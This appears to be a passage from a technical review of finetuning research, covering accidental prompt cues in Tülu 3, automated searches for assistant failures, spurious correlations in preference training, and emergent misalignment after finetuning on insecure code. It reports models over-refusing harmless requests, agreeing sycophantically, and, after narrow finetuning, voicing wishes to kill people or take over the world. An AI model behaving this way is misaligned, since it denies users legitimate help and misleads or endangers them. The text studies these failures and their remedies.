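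Target-SFT had the highest average in all ten combinations of model and data that Xie and colleagues tested. Its teacher supplies information that the dataset lacks, so it is fairer to compare Target-SFT with distillation than with standard finetuning.

The third row is a problem for the rule that −p suits models that already know the subject, because the same mathematical model did better with weighting by p on one mathematics dataset and with the standard loss on the other. The fourth row shows a much larger gap than Li and colleagues found. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same medical dataset and reached 47.2% with the standard loss and 45.9% with −p. Which objective works better evidently depends on details of the data and training that nobody has yet identified, so a developer should try both.

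Accuracy on single answers also doesn't measure the effect on variety. *PriFT* (2026) compared finetuning methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that DFT, a method essentially equivalent to −p, left a large share of tokens with almost no uncertainty. DFT did well with a few attempts per problem but gained less from additional ones. The proposed alternative takes its token weights from the pretrained model instead of the model in training, so a token does not gain weight just because training has made it more probable. It stayed strong from 1 to 64 attempts.

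*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) confirms across several models that the standard loss also reduces variety. The paper proposes an objective that preserves more variety, but leaves open how this affects later reinforcement learning. *SED-SFT* (2026) instead adds a term that rewards uncertainty, except at positions where few continuations make sense.

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) tested its models after both finetuning and reinforcement learning. Its method skips tokens where the model is very uncertain and has a high KL divergence, so that finetuning does not force one particular continuation. After finetuning on 3,000 examples, its models generally had higher pass@1 and pass@32 than models trained with other objectives, and they kept their lead after reinforcement learning on 43,000 more examples. At least in mathematics, then,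 developers can sometimes keep the variety that later training needs without giving up accuracy on the first attempt.

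## Accidental cues in assistant training data

The alternative losses for mathematics change how strongly each token of a response influences training, but they don't control which features of the prompt the model uses to predict that token. Developers usually assemble an assistant's training data from many smaller datasets, such as those for code, refusing harmful requests and correcting false claims. Each dataset has its own style of prompt, so a model can often predict the kind of response from the style alone. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models learn such shortcuts and that these cause odd failures in widely used assistants.

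### When a cue fits better than the facts

Their clearest example comes from Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with all its training data. One of its datasets, CoCoNot, has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them are questions about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, which the training answer says he did not. When a question has the same form, the finished model also denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did.

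A hypothetical example shows why likelihood can favour this behaviour. Suppose one model checks the facts imperfectly and gives the right kind of answer (a denial or a date) a probability of 0.9, so its loss on that choice is 0.105 nats. A second model denies everything in questions of this form, and its loss is zero because every such question in the training data is about a false invention. Likelihood favours the second model although it ignores the facts, which is objective mismatch. If the first model knew the facts about every invention with certainty, both losses would be zero and the problem would be underspecification.

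Now suppose that 6 of the 250 questions are about real inventions. A model that uses only the form of the question cannot get its average loss below 0.113 nats, so a rule of checking the facts fits the data better. Training may still not find that rule, so a developer might need more than six such questions.

Murray and colleagues tested this remedy by training models on different numbers of false and true inventions. Either removing false ones or adding true ones made the models less likely to deny true facts, and the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every case. Leaving out CoCoNot also made them less likely to deny true facts, so the habit came partly from that dataset's examples of pushing back.

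Another cue is harmless but shows how closely a model can match its data. In more than 100,000 of Tülu 3's examples, the answer to a mathematics problem in two numbered parts ends with "I hope it is correct". The answers to 93% of such problems end this way. Models trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it, and models trained on a mixture used it at intermediate rates.

### Searching for failures with SURF

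Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find failures that nobody has thought to test for. It only needs to send prompts to a model and read the responses, so it also works on commercial models. The developer writes a rubric that describes a behaviour and explains when it is inappropriate. The search then repeats four steps:

1. SURF draws up to five attributes from a long list of short descriptions, such as "The query is in Russian". The list describes prompts in Tülu 3's training data.
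2. A language model writes a prompt that has all the chosen attributes. Each round typically produces 360 prompts.
3. The model under test responds, and a judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 by how badly it violates the rubric.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far. Each attribute's weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have it, and attributes with more weight are more likely to come up in the next round.

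For instance, an attribute shared by kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 has a weight of 240, while an attribute found only in the prompt that scored 90 has a weight of 90. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel because each tends to settle on a different kind of failure.

The table shows the percentage of the 75 search results for each model and behaviour that violated the rubric. "Analysis" means focusing on a task and ignoring other needs, such as the user's distress. "Contradiction" means telling users they are wrong when they are right. Newer models have replaced most of these models.

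| Model | Refusal of a harmless request | Contradiction | Analysis | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

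These figures come from a search designed to find failures, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter one. A low figure could also mean that the search worked badly for that behaviour. However, the failures do recur. The researchers took the 45 best prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, except in the mathematics search.

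Some failures depend on small differences in wording. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said the sum was incorrect, then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. In 20 attempts at each wording, it always rejected "Is 2+5=7?" but never rejected "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Claude Opus 4.5 received a message from a parent who had accidentally locked their son in his room, and treated it as a riddle. The training data for these models are not public, so Murray and colleagues could not trace the failures to particular examples.

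### Tracing failures with TURF

For Tülu 3, they could look for the cause using a second tool, TURF. It first has a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups with similar meanings.

When a model fails on a prompt, one judge describes the response without seeing the rubric, and a second picks the descriptions that best explain the failure. TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses most similar to the chosen ones and counts how many of their prompts belong to each group. The suspected cue is the feature of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

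When Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code, TURF pointed to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. A cue can also come from very few examples. Only 220 of about 940,000 prompts teach Tülu 3 who made it, yet it sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2 too.

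TURF's count does not correct for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a very common feature can score highly without causing anything. Its result is best treated as a hypothesis to test by changing the prompts or the training data.

Murray and colleagues changed the prompts in two such tests. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets uses LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the others. In that dataset, 65% of the answers use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these answers it has to make up the program's output. Adding LaTeX to other mathematics questions, without changing their meaning, increased Tülu 3's use of the library by 50% and lowered its accuracy.

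In the second test, they reformatted 1,500 logic questions to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which usually have very short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often just a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The change hardly affected Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, so it is unlikely that the new layout simply made the questions harder.

Later training did not reliably remove such cues. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned the measured cues, though the smallest followed them most consistently. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions for its Claude apps, greatly reduced the failures in Claude models but did not eliminate them. Any earlier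 conversation also helped. Tülu 3 was less likely to deny a true invention even when the question followed examples of the unwanted denials. The training examples had no earlier conversation, so its absence was probably part of the cue.

### Sentence patterns as cues

Grammar can also be a cue. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may give the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect by finetuning models on artificial data.

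The 21,606 training examples use facts from Wikipedia that link pairs of things, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. They cover 17 such relations, and each relation has its own sentence pattern, defined by parts of speech. The wording is deliberately neutral. For instance, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country.

They finetuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes to complete these sentences. They then tested the models on each fact in its own pattern and in a pattern from another subject area, such as a country fact in the pattern for genres. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the same part of speech, and wrote paraphrases with a different structure. The table shows the percentage of correct completions by the instruction-trained models.

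| Wording | 1B, own pattern | 1B, other pattern | 7B, own pattern | 7B, other pattern | 13B, own pattern | 13B, other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 | 42 | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 40 | 91 | 43 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 41 | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | 24 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | 53 | 44 | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

The antonym results are the best evidence that patterns can override meaning. The models completed the sentences the same way even when antonyms reversed each sentence's claim about the pair. Larger models handled paraphrases better, but they still lost about half their accuracy when a fact appeared in another subject's pattern.

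The drop between patterns is harder to interpret. Because the wording is neutral, the pattern is often the only sign of which relation the sentence is about. A person reading that Paris "shares an established relationship with" something could not know that the expected answer was a country. The models may therefore have learned to use the pattern because they needed it to predict the answer. Accuracy also collapsed with random words, so the sequence of parts of speech was not enough to produce the right answer. The cue seems to be familiar phrasing rather than grammar alone.

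Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions made by inserting examples from older datasets into fixed templates. One task is to judge the sentiment of tweets. For each example, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. The next table shows percentage accuracy after they replaced words in the templates with synonyms.

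| Model | Familiar templates | Unfamiliar templates |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 36 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33 | 33 |

This method makes a gap likely even without a cue from training, because a model that answers correctly with one wording will probably do so with a similar one, whatever the reason. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these tasks, and Shaib and colleagues describe their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative. The finetuning experiment therefore supports their account better than the tests on larger models do. They did not test reasoning models.

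### Whether another objective avoids the cue

In one study, no training method was consistently best at resisting accidental cues, even though some methods learned from bad responses as well as good ones. The study planted weak (10%) or strong (90%) correlations in training data and tested ordinary finetuning and two preference methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, while KTO trains on single responses labelled good or bad. Stronger correlations often, but not always, made the models worse. The preference methods remained relatively robust in mathematics, while ordinary finetuning did better on complex tasks that depend heavily on context.

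Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain why DPO can learn cues too. In a simplified model, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Some of them determine its quality, and others, such as length, merely tend to accompany it. DPO minimises the same kind of loss as the reward model for Reddit summaries, the average of

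−ln σ(m)

where σ is again the logistic function and the margin m is the preferred response's score minus the other's. Any feature that helps predict the winner can lower this loss. With one true feature and one cue, each scaled so that its squared difference between the two responses averages 1, the result for small margins is

weight on the cue = (2/β) × (μ_cue − r × μ_true) / (1 − r²)

Here μ is a feature's average advantage in preferred responses, r is the average product of the two features' differences, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The cue's weight is zero only if μ_cue equals r × μ_true, meaning the cue adds nothing to a linear prediction of the winner once the true feature is known. The formula does not depend on the number of examples, so more data from the same source cannot remove the weight.

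Their experimental results are consistent with this. They trained a small neural network on preference pairs and tested it on data in which the correlation between cue and quality was reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

As a remedy, they propose adding ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in the cue, and choosing the "winner" of each at random. The model can lower its loss on ties only by giving both responses the same score. In the simplest case, ties multiply the weight on the cue by at most

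a / (a + (1 − a) × k)

where a is the share of ordinary pairs and k is the variance of the cue's differences in ties divided by that in ordinary pairs. With a quarter of the data made up of ties and k = 5, the weight falls to 37.5% of its former value or less.

They also finetuned Llama-3.2-1B to choose between hotels. Features such as price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as lobby size were almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. The table shows accuracy in per cent and includes a third result from the researchers' own account, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*.

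| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With ties that differ little in the cues | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With ties that differ greatly in the cues | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The last two rows used the same amount of data, so the larger differences in the cues must explain the better result with reversed correlation. As one reader objected, adding ties does amount to changing the dataset until the correlation is weaker. But the developer does not have to name the cue, because ties that vary in many ways counteract many cues at once. Somebody still has to judge which responses are equally good, and a judge who favours long answers, for example, will mark unequal responses as ties.

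The true inventions that Murray and colleagues added have a similar effect in ordinary finetuning, because they also make the cue less predictive. In both cases, the improvement came from new examples rather than a different loss.

### Tests that break the correlation

A random validation split cannot reveal a cue, because the cue predicts the right response as well in the validation data as in training. If all 250 questions about inventions concern false ones, any questions the developer holds out from that set will too. A model that denies everything will then have a lower validation loss than one that checks the facts and is sometimes unsure.

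*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a simple example of a test that reveals when a model relies on such a cue. In its training data, every positive restaurant review mentions the ambiance and no negative review does. A model that looked only for mentions of ambiance would classify every review correctly in a validation set with the same pattern, but would misclassify all 4,279 test reviews, which break the pattern. Developers should report results on such pattern-breaking examples separately, because if they made up 2% of an ordinary validation set, the same model would still score 98%.

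Reformatting prompts without changing their meaning, as Murray and colleagues did, is often the test that takes the least work, because it needs no new answers. A model trained on other data is a useful control. Ties can also serve as a test, since any margin between two equally good responses must come from features that do not matter. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) average the squared margin over a held-out set of ties to measure a model's reliance on such features. They also found that training on a few well-chosen ties, such as those with the largest margins, reduced this reliance about as much as training on a larger random selection.

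Most of these tests require a guess at the cue, and reading the data may not provide one. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. Machine-learning researchers who read 64 of these datasets predicted the change in 63% of trials, where chance was 50%. A frontier language model scored 86%. A developer could therefore ask a strong model to suggest possible cues, run a search such as SURF on the finetuned model, and then test the candidates by reformatting prompts.

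### When a cue is useful

Many cues are useful. For example, people who write in LaTeX usually want mathematics. Moya and colleagues' analysis partly supports this view. To a first approximation, relying on a cue does no harm if the cue has the same relation to quality in use as it had in training. When that relation changes, performance changes in proportion to the weight on the cue multiplied by the change in the cue's average advantage.

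Whether a cue helps therefore depends on what users ask. In the hypothetical example, the model that checks facts is right 90% of the time, so denying everything would be better only if more than 90% of users' questions about inventions concerned false ones. That was true of the training data but is very unlikely to be true of real users, who mostly ask about things that exist.

The experiments also suggest that a model can often perform well without the cue. The hotel model kept its 92% accuracy on the original kind of data when ties reduced its reliance on irrelevant details, and models given Tülu 3's training still learned to reject false claims after the researchers added true ones. A cue is more useful when the model cannot infer the right behaviour from the prompt's content.

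Developers can estimate the harm by collecting real prompts that contain a suspected cue and checking how often the behaviour it triggers is appropriate. They should also consider how serious the errors are. Unwanted code is a small nuisance, but answering a parent whose child is locked in a room as if the message were a riddle is a serious error, even if most similar messages are riddles.

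## Narrow finetuning: models that fit the same data and behave differently

A model that has learned an accidental cue misbehaves on prompts that resemble part of its training data. Finetuning can also change a model's behaviour on prompts unlike that data. In the best-known case, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o was finetuned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

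### Insecure code and harmful answers

In the training examples, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) reproduces an example in which the code is meant to fetch data only from addresses at mycompany.com. An unescaped dot in the search pattern makes the code also accept notmycompany.com, which an attacker could register.

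After finetuning, GPT-4o sometimes said it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate depended heavily on the questions. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The rate was 20% on eight questions the team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting.

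Betley and colleagues ran two controls. A model finetuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the change. In the other control, the assistant still wrote insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate educational purpose, which largely prevented the broad misalignment. Learning to write insecure code therefore doesn't by itself make a model malicious. The effect depends on what the request implies about the assistant that answers it.

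Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They finetuned each one separately on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds, and had it complete 240 sentence openings. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a plan to confront the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code model scored than the secure-code model, which controls for any harm that finetuning on code might do in general.

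| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no significant gap with either seed. Emergent misalignment is therefore far from universal, and it was most consistent in the largest models. Results also varied with the seed, as D'Amour and colleagues would expect of an underspecified pipeline, but two seeds per model are too few to measure that variation.

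### Two changes that fit the same examples

Likelihood training evaluates the model only on the prompts in the dataset. Suppose one model writes insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behaves as before, while another has become malicious in general. If both give the training responses the same probability, they have the same loss. The dataset contains no prompts from users who are bored or want medical advice, so how the models would respond to those users doesn't affect the loss.

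In the educational control, the user asks for vulnerable code for a class on security. A helpful assistant would write it, so the model can learn to predict these responses without becoming any less helpful, and the broad change is less useful for fitting the data. When nobody has asked for a flaw, the same code looks like the work of a careless or malicious assistant.

In *Selective Generalization*, a post on an AI safety research forum, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues built a simple artificial version of this problem. They taught a two-billion-parameter Gemma model a rule that assigns a colour to a point on a plane, given its position and a word. The words came from seven categories, such as animals, foods and positive emotions. Once the model had learned the rule perfectly, they finetuned it on new colours for positive emotions only. It learned the new colours, but its accuracy on every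 other category fell to zero. The new examples were consistent with changing the rule for one category or for all seven, and training changed it for all seven.

In a more realistic experiment, they finetuned a small Gemma model on problems about the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two numbers. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked the assistant to confirm it. The proposed answers were always correct, so the assistant always agreed. A model could therefore fit the data either by checking the user's arithmetic or by sycophancy, which here means agreeing whether or not the user is right.

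Finetuning improved the model's mathematics, including on remainder problems, which were absent from the dataset. It also made the model more sycophantic. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, Azarbal and colleagues counted how often the model confirmed a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly when asked plainly. This rate rose for questions about divisors and other mathematics and, to a lesser extent, for questions about capital cities and medical advice. Results varied widely between repeated runs, which is further evidence that the data did not fully determine the behaviour.

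Likelihood may have slightly favoured the sycophantic rule, because a model that checks imperfectly will sometimes get a training example wrong, as with Tülu 3's questions about inventions.

### Looking for a better-behaved model at the same loss

If narrow and broad changes fit the data equally well, some training runs might produce a model that learns the task and stays well behaved elsewhere. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for such runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), an ICML workshop paper. They finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times, using schedules that lowered the learning rate smoothly, restarted it, or raised and lowered it in cycles.

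They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also gave less harmful answers. The table shows the largest difference in harmlessness within any such pair, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the correlation between loss and harmlessness across runs. A positive correlation means that models that fit the financial advice better tend to be more harmful.

| Test questions | Number | Largest difference | Correlation |
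|---|---|---|---|
| From the original study | 24 | 17.0 | 0.83 |
| General user questions | 24 | 18.8 | 0.30 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Questions that invite harm | 24 | 15.7 | 0.45 |
| Questions that invite harm | 320 | 2.1 | 0.75 |

With 24 questions, some runs seemed much better behaved than others at the same or a higher loss. The advantage nearly vanished with 200 or more questions, so most of it was probably luck in the choice of questions.

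This is evidence against the simple account that many equally good solutions exist and random details of training select one. In these runs, a better fit to the risky advice usually came with more harm elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one. If the general solution also fits the data slightly better, part of the problem is objective mismatch rather than underspecification, and a developer who only reruns training will keep getting misaligned models.

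However, the search covered only one model, one dataset and low-rank finetuning, and runs with different schedules ended with similar loss curves. Zhang and colleagues add in their slides that they may not have reached a meaningfully different solution. They varied the path of training but kept the objective and the data fixed, and other researchers have had more success by changing one or the other.

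Stopping training early can also let a model learn most of the task before its behaviour changes noticeably elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training on insecure code and looked for the last one whose alignment was not significantly worse than the secure-code model's. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned between 75% and 100% of the insecure-code skill by this checkpoint, and 93% on average. But they chose each checkpoint by its alignment score, and the absence of a significant difference doesn't rule out a small one. A developer who tries this should test the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

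### Why a narrow change spreads

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) explains geometrically why training on a few examples changes a model's output on others. For each input, there are directions in parameter space in which a small step changes the model's output. Gradient descent moves the parameters along the directions for the finetuning examples. If another input shares those directions, its output has to change too.

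In an invented example, a model has two parameters. It multiplies each of the two numbers in its input by the corresponding parameter and adds the results. Finetuning trains it to raise its output for the input (1, 0) by 1. Gradient descent adds 1 to the first parameter and leaves the second unchanged. This also raises the output for the input (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6, although fitting the training data did not require this.

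The model can fit the training example just as well without this side effect if the first parameter rises by 1 and the second falls by 0.75, which leaves the output for (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. But this update has a length of 1.25 rather than 1, so gradient descent doesn't reach it, and a penalty on large parameter changes would move the model even further from it. The side effect occurs because the training example doesn't determine the second parameter, so its value depends on the training method.

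For more complicated models, Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the form

spillover ≥ c × (γ × r / σ)²

Spillover is half the average squared change in outputs on the other inputs. Here r is the size of the change that the finetuning examples require, σ is how strongly the parameters influence the outputs on those examples, and c is a constant. The overlap, γ, measures how strongly a step along a finetuning direction affects the other inputs, using the direction that affects them least. In the invented example, r = σ = 1, γ = 0.6 and c = 1/2, so the spillover is 0.18.

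The proof assumes squared error instead of likelihood, and parameters that stay close to their starting values. The bound also weakens as the number of examples grows, since a larger set is more likely to include a direction with little effect elsewhere. The experiments used only linear and simple nonlinear models. The result makes spillover unsurprising, but it does not show whether the changes in a language model will be harmful.

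Li, Dai and colleagues found a related pattern in language models of 14 to 32 billion parameters. After finetuning on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The study used 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured each prompt's distance from the average finetuning prompt in the original model's internal representations. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These correlations are for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result, so the relation for a single prompt is weaker.

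The format of the data also affected misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the same content either as a request for advice or as a programming task. For example, in a dataset containing only odd tastes in art and music, they turned a sentence expressing fondness for "out-of-tune recorder solos" into a function that returns that sentence. The programming versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. Most test questions are ordinary conversation, which is closer to the advice format.

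They use this to argue against a popular explanation of emergent misalignment, that finetuning makes a model adopt an evil persona. When they told a model in its prompt to be evil, the harm in its answers did not depend on the distance from any dataset. The argument rules out a persona that takes over completely, but a persona that emerges more strongly on prompts similar to the training data would give the same pattern.

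### Penalising changes elsewhere

The two-parameter example suggests that a developer should limit how much the model's outputs change on other inputs, rather than how much its parameters change. One of the seven methods that Azarbal and colleagues compared does this by penalizing the KL divergence between the original and new models' predictions on examples from outside the task. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty to protect old facts.

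The methods had to work with a small set of extra examples that did not cover all the situations in which problems appeared. In one test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice while trying to keep its other answers harmless. Mixing about 300 examples of good behaviour into the training data did not help. Giving those examples more weight did, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The two best compromises came from applying the KL penalty to the same examples and from direct preference optimisation on pairs of good and bad answers.

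In the extra examples for the mathematics dataset, the assistant corrected users who had named the wrong capital city. The KL penalty did well again, as did a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations. Gradient projection, which removes from each update the part that would affect the loss on the extra examples, gave the best single result. With six runs per method, the confidence intervals were wide, so the ranking of these three methods is uncertain.

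All the methods gave up some task performance for better behaviour elsewhere, as expected if the narrow solution fits the data a little worse or is harder to reach. The extra examples also had to resemble the behaviour they were meant to protect. Only examples about divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about divisors. Developers therefore need some idea of where the unwanted behaviour will appear before they can use these methods.

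### Changing the prompt during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave the training examples a system prompt that told the model to show the unwanted trait, and kept the responses and the objective the same. They removed the prompt when they tested the model. In their simplest experiment, they finetuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the added prompt, the model learned to write in both Spanish and capitals. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered ordinary prompts in English but still often used capitals.

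For emergent misalignment, they used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks and on the odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that broad misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%.

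The method probably works because the prompt makes the unwanted responses likely. Log-likelihood training has little effect on tokens that are already probable, so the model has less to learn about the trait. The model may also learn to show the trait only when prompted to. Either possibility would explain the result of the educational control, since a request for vulnerable code also makes such code likely.

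Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by creating the association themselves. They taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Then, adding "You are Bob" to the training examples worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. A parallel test with an assistant called Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt that described the hidden flaw reduced misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaw did not.

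Even after inoculation, system prompts that merely mention writing code could bring back broadly misaligned answers, and Tan and colleagues could not fully explain why. Developers should therefore test an inoculated model under a range of system prompts, since the problem may not appear under the default one.

The prompt also has to suit the base model. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training tend to suppress it more strongly afterwards. In one of their tests, a model trained on playful, brief answers stayed playful but lost almost all its brevity. They also found that some prompts overshot and pushed the model in the opposite direction. Trying the prompt on the base model first takes little effort and can reveal a poor choice.

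### The starting point

The base model also affects which solution finetuning reaches. The pretrained models that Yang and Park finetuned on city locations had similar losses but generalised very differently. To find out why, they intervened on the models' internal representations of the cities. Supplying the true coordinates raised accuracy on questions that mixed the two regions from 0.17 to 0.90, but accuracy stayed at 0.17 when they assigned the coordinates to the wrong cities.

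They also trained two poor models to copy the internal representations of a good one, which raised their accuracy after finetuning to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to copy the good model's output probabilities brought their predictions closer to its own but did not improve accuracy. Two base models can therefore give similar outputs and still respond differently to finetuning. The result partly carried over to Pythia-160M, a small language model. Copying representations from a better model raised its accuracy on questions that combine two facts from 0.22 to 0.40, while a control trained to stay close to its own original representations reached 0.26.

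Pretraining data can also affect how far bad behaviour spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) pretrained small models on artificial tasks with varying amounts of misaligned data, then finetuned them to misbehave on one task. When that task was hard, the spread to other areas, relative to the change on the task itself, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 with more misaligned pretraining data.

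### Equal scores before the next stage of training

Two finetuned models can differ in ways that show up only after further training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained three low-rank adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on correct solutions to math problems. The first was trained on 579 solutions, repeated about eight times each, and the second on 4,480 solutions, used once each. The third was trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a new solution each time. All three received the same number of updates.

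The table shows percentage accuracy on competition problems before and after later training that did not teach mathematics. The last two columns show stress tests with only 20 updates but three times the learning rate. In the final test, the model learned to answer short puzzles without showing its working.

| First stage | Before | One pass over instructions | Instructions, high rate | Bare answers, high rate |
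|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated solutions | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Many solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Repeated problems, new solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

Since the third adapter was unharmed, the damage came from repeating the same texts, not from having few problems. This damage did not show in the loss on the new task. In another test, the first two adapters trained on general chat data and reached nearly equal training losses (0.97 and 0.96), but only the second kept its earlier ability in mathematics, with 94.9% accuracy against 85.4% for the first.

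The ability had not disappeared, since five updates on 160 worked solutions after the high-rate training on instructions closed 98% of the gap between these two adapters. Including a few of the original solutions in a gentler later stage prevented the loss altogether. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) reports an even larger effect of such replay for a Mistral model. Accuracy on the old task was 5.4% without replay and 97.8% with it, while accuracy on the new task was 92.4% without replay and 93.8% with it.

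A different use of likelihood did give a warning. Before the later stage, Sheikh measured the probability each adapted model assigned to solutions written by the base model. Repetition had lowered their log-probability by 0.11 nats per token, while the other two adapters had hardly changed it. But a fourth adapter, trained once on the base model's more predictable solutions, showed three-quarters of that drop and lost no performance in the stress tests. The measure can therefore identify models that need further testing, but it cannot predict how much performance they will lose.

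These results qualify the finding by Kopiczko and colleagues that many passes over a few solutions can beat one pass over many. Kopiczko and colleagues measured accuracy right after finetuning, and Sheikh's base model could already solve nearly all of the problems. When Sheikh taught a procedure that the base model could not carry out within the token limit, repetition hurt mainly because the model learned less initially.

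### When a judge mistakes style for misalignment

Most measurements of emergent misalignment use a language model to judge the answers. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post about a student project, argues that such judges often count the style of the finetuning data as misalignment. The students finetuned Qwen3-4B on ordinary datasets, asked the resulting models the original study's 48 questions, and judged the answers with that study's method.

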